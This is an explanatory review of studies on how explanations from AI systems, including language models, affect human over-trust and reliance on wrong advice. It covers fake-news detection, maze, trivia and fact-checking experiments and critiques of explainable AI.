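Xia Hu, who led the Texas A&M team, worked on an experiment on over-trust. In *Machine Learning Explanations to Prevent Overtrust in Fake News Detection*, Mohseni, Yang and colleagues (2020) asked people on Mechanical Turk to review a list of news stories, half of them fake, and choose 12 true ones to share. The researchers removed participants who had rushed or barely used the interface, which left 201 of the original 220.

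One group worked without AI. The others could click to see an AI's verdict on each story, and the AI was right exactly 75 percent of the time. One of these groups got only the verdict and the AI's confidence. The rest also got explanations: a heatmap of important keywords, charts of how much each related article and its source counted toward the verdict, or both.

With both kinds of explanation, 75.05 percent of the stories people shared were true, compared with 68.4 percent for people who had no AI. That difference was borderline significant, and adding explanations to the AI's verdict had no significant effect. Participants could have reached about 75 percent without reading any explanations by sharing only the stories that the AI labeled true.

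Explanations did change how people saw the AI.

| What people saw | Average guess at the AI's accuracy (actually 75%) | Rate of agreement with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 53% | About 0.70 |
| Verdict and keyword heatmap | 46% | 0.51 |
| Verdict and article and source charts | 59% | About 0.70 |
| Verdict and both kinds of explanation | 50% | About 0.70 |

Mohseni and colleagues concluded that the heatmap helped people avoid over-trusting the AI. Participants discovered that the AI judged stories by their keywords, thought this was a poor way to detect fake news, and relied on the AI less.

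The data do not support this conclusion well. Every group underestimated the AI's accuracy on average, the heatmap group by the most, so there was little sign of over-trust to prevent. Mohseni and colleagues also do not report agreement separately for right and wrong verdicts, so people with the heatmap may have rejected right verdicts as well as wrong ones. Some may not have looked at the verdicts at all. Agreement counted only when a participant had opened the verdict, and the heatmap group did this significantly less often than the group with both kinds of explanation.

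A user who sees that an AI looks at keywords may have good reason to be wary, because the AI could be right on 75 percent of these stories and do much worse on next year's news. Similarly, Huang and colleagues suspected that people should not trust a robot that performs well but treats the wrong situations as critical. This is a reason for caution about new kinds of cases, but it does not help a user decide which of the AI's current verdicts to believe.

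The heatmap did not help people predict the AI's verdicts either. People who saw it guessed correctly 55 percent of the time, the lowest rate of any group, and no kind of explanation was significantly better than none. Yet 63.5 percent of the heatmap group mentioned keywords when they described how the AI worked, compared with 17.9 percent of people who saw only verdicts. They could describe its method correctly and still fail to predict its verdict on a given story. Mohseni and colleagues worded the abstract of their 2021 published version a little more carefully, writing that people adjusted their trust to "their perceptions of model limitations".

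### First impressions

A user's trust also depends on which of a system's successes and failures the user sees first. Nourani, Roy and colleagues studied this with a video search tool in *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance in Explainable AI Systems* (2021). One of the researchers was Vibhav Gogate, who led the University of Texas at Dallas team in DARPA's program. The tool used the same collection of cooking videos on which his team had demonstrated its DARPA system.

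The participants, 110 students after exclusions, checked whether a kitchen's staff followed a list of rules, such as cutting carrots only on rectangular boards. They could search 30 videos for an activity, and the AI sorted the videos into matches and non-matches. Four of the rules involved things the AI recognized well, and four involved things it often got wrong. Half of the students started with the rules that were easy for the AI, and the rest started with the hard ones. About half of each group also got explanations, which showed the video segments each result was based on, the activities the AI had detected there and its confidence in them.

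Students who saw the AI's strengths first made significantly more mistakes about the rules. Nourani and colleagues attribute this to automation bias, saying that a good first impression led students to rely on the AI too much. Students who saw its weaknesses first made fewer mistakes but underestimated the AI's strengths. Explanations had no significant effect on mistakes, whichever rules came first, although Nourani and colleagues had expected explanations to weaken the effect of first impressions and improve both performance and understanding.

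Afterward, the students predicted whether the AI would count particular video frames as matches. Those who had seen explanations were right 59.9 percent of the time and those who had not were right 60.1 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for guessing. But the students who had seen explanations were significantly more confident in their predictions. The difference was clearest among those who had seen the AI's weaknesses first. Seeing the weaknesses first made students without explanations less confident, which was reasonable given how little they understood, while explanations kept confidence high.

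Students with explanations also ran significantly fewer searches for each rule. The explanations may have answered questions they would otherwise have searched for, or the students may have felt they understood the AI and stopped checking sooner.

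## When do explanations reduce reliance on wrong AI advice, and when do they increase it?

*The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance* (Dzindolet and colleagues, 2003) gave an early warning that explanations can increase undeserved trust. Students looked for a camouflaged soldier in photographs with help from an automated aid. Those who saw the aid make mistakes came to distrust it, even when it was reliable. When the researchers told students why the aid might make mistakes, the explanation seems to have reassured them, and they trusted the aid and relied on it more even when it did not deserve their trust.

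People may take the presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent, without weighing what the explanation contains. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people trusted real explanations about as much as placebo explanations with no useful information in them. If so, explanations will raise acceptance of right and wrong advice alike.

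Another possible reason is that checking takes effort. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking against the potential gain. A user can do the task alone, use the explanation to check the AI's answer, or accept the answer, which takes almost no effort. On this account, over-reliance is a choice, and designers can influence it by making checks easier or correct answers more rewarding. The two mechanisms can work together, since someone who takes an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent will see less point in checking its answer.

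### Reviews, logic questions and mazes

In many earlier studies, people made better decisions when an AI's recommendations came with explanations, but the AI was so much more accurate than the people that they would have done better still by accepting all of them. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, avoided this problem by choosing tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Their 1,626 crowd workers judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). The AI was right on 84 percent of the reviews and 65 percent of the logic questions.

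One group saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Other groups also saw an explanation. For reviews, this was usually a highlight on the words that counted most toward the AI's answer. For logic questions, the researchers had prepared a short argument for the answer. On beer reviews, people were right 82 percent of the time working alone, 89 percent with the AI's answer and confidence, and 88 percent when they also saw an explanation of that answer. Explanations made no significant difference to accuracy on the other two tasks either.

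Explaining the AI's answer tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right, but on beer reviews and logic questions it made them less accurate when the AI was wrong. The averages combined these opposite effects. Bansal and colleagues concluded that explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's advice whether or not it was right.

The book review results do not fit that conclusion, because explaining the AI's answer raised accuracy by 5 percent when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot the AI's mistakes on book reviews by themselves. Participants also learned after each review whether they had been right, which may have led them to rely on the AI less.

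Vasconcelos and colleagues then looked for conditions under which explanations would reduce over-reliance. Participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze, with advice from a simulated AI that was right 80 percent of the time. In the explanation condition, a highlighted line showed the AI's path from the start to its chosen exit. When the AI was wrong, the line passed through a wall.

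The first of their five experiments had 340 participants and three sizes of maze. In the small and medium mazes, people accepted wrong advice about as often with the highlighted path as without it, although the researchers had expected the path to help in the medium ones. In the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50, people with the path accepted less wrong advice. Their overall accuracy also rose, so any increase in rejecting right advice did not outweigh this benefit. In later experiments, over-reliance fell further when the explanation was easier to follow, and also fell when a correct answer earned more money.

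The effort needed to check the AI's answer could explain why these results differ. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that when the AI answers a question about a passage, reading its explanation takes about as much effort as reading the passage, so the explanation saves the user little. But with a large maze, following a line to see whether it hits a wall is much quicker than solving the maze.

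The tasks also differed in how visible the errors were. In the maze, every wrong explanation contained an error that anyone could see. When an AI wrongly judges a beer review to be positive, the words it highlights may still be good evidence of a positive opinion, and a user who checks them will find nothing wrong. To reduce over-reliance, an explanation probably has to be both easy to check and visibly faulty when the answer is wrong. Even that may not be enough if people are busy, as with the gauges in Skitka's flight simulation.

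### Language models: longer explanations

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, explain most of their answers without being asked. These explanations are usually arguments that the answer is correct, and may not describe how the model reached it. But when Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, watched 16 people use ChatGPT, nine took its explanations to be at least partly accurate accounts of how it had reached its answers.

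A fluent argument for a wrong answer can be hard to check. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people can tell from an explanation whether an answer is right. Across the main experiments, 301 people read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o and estimated the probability that each was correct. These models are now well behind the best.

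The researchers measured discrimination as the chance that a person gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.6. The models' internal probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78, so they contained information about likely errors that the explanations left out.

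The researchers then varied the length. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones had 24 to 34. A third version had no reasoning, only a statement such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]." People were more confident in answers with longer explanations but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, scoring 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no reasoning. The extra confidence must therefore have gone to wrong answers as well as right ones. Because Steyvers and colleagues measured confidence, their result is not direct evidence that people accept more wrong advice when explanations are longer.

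Wording helped more than length. In cases the researchers selected because the explanation sounded about as sure as the model's internal probability warranted, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. On the multiple-choice questions, people also chose their own answers, but they were no more accurate because they rarely knew enough to replace a wrong answer with a right one. DARPA's analyst might benefit more from an explanation that sounds unsure, by setting the doubtful item aside or asking a colleague.

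### Explanations compared with sources

Kim and colleagues followed their ChatGPT observations with an experiment that did measure acceptance. They gave 308 people difficult factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. A fictional AI called Theta answered each question and was right half the time. Its answer came alone, with an explanation, with links to three sources, or with both.

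| What people saw | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People who saw only the AI's answer agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones. This happened because Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot study could answer correctly.

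Explanations raised agreement with right answers by 11 points and with wrong answers by almost 5. Kim and colleagues report no significant difference between the two increases, so the result is stronger evidence that explanations made people more likely to agree with the AI in general than that explanations helped them tell right answers from wrong ones. Because the increase in the sample was larger for right answers, explanations would still have produced more correct decisions on average, even with an AI that was right only half the time.

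Sources, by contrast, raised agreement with right answers by 6 points and lowered agreement with wrong answers by 10. When people already had sources, adding an explanation raised agreement with right answers by 6.5 points and with wrong answers by almost 9, which reversed most of the drop in agreement with wrong answers that sources had produced.

The benefit of sources was limited, because 189 of the 308 people never clicked on one. When the AI was wrong, people who clicked gave the correct answer only 37 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for those who had sources but did not click. People chose whether to click, so some of this difference may be because more careful people were more likely to do so. The sources were also real and mostly accurate, which chatbot users cannot count on.

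Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers did contain a sign of the AI's mistake, because they contradicted themselves. In one, the AI wrote that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million. People agreed with 69.7 percent of the wrong answers that had contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3 percent of those that had consistent ones. As with the wall in the maze, readers could find the contradiction without knowing the answer. Kim and colleagues did not create the contradictions or assign them at random, so differences between the questions could have contributed to the gap. None of the explanations for right answers contradicted themselves, so the effect of contradictions on agreement with right answers was not tested.

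### Putting the evidence on the same screen

If people rarely click on links, a designer could put the evidence in front of them. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a fact-checking experiment with 208 people. Each person saw eight claims, each with a language model's verdict of true or false and its percentage certainty. Without leaving the page, they could click to read two documents the model had used. For each claim, they chose either to use the AI's verdict or to do more research. The AI was wrong on half of the claims.

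One group got an explanation of how the documents supported the AI's verdict. Another got an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, which pointed out where passages agreed or conflicted. A third group got only the verdict and the AI's certainty.

| What people saw | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 72.8% | 35.5% |
| Explanation of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
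| Explanation of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |

No difference between groups was significant, for right or wrong verdicts. Warren and colleagues conclude that explanations do not necessarily increase over-reliance when people have access to the evidence. This conclusion is reasonable, but the experiment could easily have missed a small effect. Use of wrong verdicts was 4 points higher when the verdict was explained, close to the rise Kim and colleagues found in a larger experiment.

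People in all three groups used right verdicts about twice as often as wrong ones, so they told them apart much better than people in Kim and colleagues' experiment did. The evidence probably helped, since almost everyone opened at least some of it and 64 percent opened both documents for every claim. But every group had the documents, so the experiment cannot isolate their effect. Rejecting a verdict was also easier than in Kim and colleagues' task, because people could ask for more research without committing to the opposite answer.

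Explanations made people check less. 83 percent of people without explanations opened all the documents, compared with 55 to 57 percent of people with them. Checking less did no measurable harm in this study, perhaps because the explanations quoted or summarized the documents. Warren and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation that quoted the documents selectively could be more dangerous.

### Explanations that cite specific evidence

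Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied people who knew their subject well and wanted to win. They ran two trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players formed teams and picked from 16 AI agents. On the questions teams answered with their agents, the players first agreed on their own answer, then saw answers from two agents, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and gave a final answer.

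The players' first answers were correct 42.8 percent of the time, and their final answers 81.7 percent. That was better than the 77.6 percent they would have scored by always picking the better of the two agents' answers. Reliance errors were rare by the kind of measure that asks for the user's own answer first. Teams failed to follow correct advice in 3.9 percent of the cases where it could have helped, and switched from a correct answer to a wrong one 1.7 percent of the time.

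The second figure leaves out most of the wrong advice that teams accepted, because a team that goes from no answer to a wrong one hasn't given up a right answer. In about half of all cases, the players had no answer or were unsure of theirs, and they then adopted an agent's answer 96.3 percent of the time. The AI was wrong in roughly a quarter of those cases.

When an explanation cited specific clues from the question, teams were 12 percent more likely to abandon their own wrong answer. In one case, one agent agreed with the players at 95 percent confidence and another disagreed at 80 percent. The players correctly switched to the second agent's answer because its explanation cited the text of the question.

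This is a benefit when the advice is right, but Gor and colleagues give no matching figure for whether such explanations also helped teams resist wrong advice. Teams tended to choose explanations that contained quotations or repeated the question's wording. The best predictors of a correct answer were whether the explanation showed an understanding of the question and whether its reasoning was coherent. Grounding in evidence was the only feature that ranked near the top for predicting both teams' choices and correct answers. An agent could therefore persuade teams by quoting the question while misunderstanding it.

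The tournaments also didn't isolate the effect of explanations. Builders chose how their own agents explained answers, so the agents that cited clues may have been better in other ways. Players gave explanations as their reason for changing an answer in only 4.4 percent of decisions, compared with 54.8 percent for agreement between the agents.

### Is calibrating trust by explanation a false assumption?

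Afroogh and colleagues, a group of nearly 50 researchers, argue that explainable AI as DARPA conceived it cannot be repaired. They list the idea that explanations can calibrate users' trust among the field's false assumptions. They are writing about explanations produced after the fact for systems too complex to read directly, including language models' explanations of their own answers.

Their case is partly empirical and partly theoretical. The main empirical evidence is an experiment whose researchers suggested that people read explanations as "a general signal of competence". The other evidence is a study of brain imaging in which GPT-4's fluent reasoning encouraged people to defer to wrong recommendations, and a study of 457 clinicians whose diagnoses became 9.1 percentage points less accurate when they used a biased AI that gave explanations. That 9.1-point figure combines the harm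 from bad advice with any effect of the explanations, so it supports only the weaker claim that explanations did not prevent the loss of accuracy.

The theoretical argument is that an explanation faithful to a complex model will be too complicated for most users, while one they can follow will misrepresent the model. Either way, users do not learn how the system works, so they have no sound basis for trusting it.

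The maze experiments show that an explanation can be useful without being faithful to how an AI works. There was no real AI behind the highlighted paths, but they still reduced over-reliance because people could use them to check the answer. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, also treats faithfulness to the model and usefulness to people as separate qualities, but warns that unfaithful explanations can give users unjustified confidence.

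Afroogh and colleagues could reply that checking an answer is not the same as calibrating trust in a system. They want qualified experts to verify what AI systems do, and a user who follows a path through a maze is also verifying. Vasconcelos and colleagues designed their experiments to keep differences in trust from affecting the results. But an explanation that exposes a wrong answer helps users see when to doubt the system, which is part of what DARPA wanted.

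Explanations also helped in studies by two of DARPA's own teams, where people became better at predicting a system's failures or chose to take control more often from the worse of two drivers. The evidence suggests that explanations can sometimes calibrate trust, but that the kinds AI systems usually give, such as highlighted words and fluent arguments, do not reliably make wrong answers easier to detect.

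### Making people think first

The main alternative is to make people think about a case before they see the AI's advice or its explanation. A system might ask users for their own answer first, or make them wait. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested such methods in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, the methods reduced reliance on wrong advice but also on right advice. People also performed best in the conditions they liked and trusted least, so users may well turn these methods off if they can.
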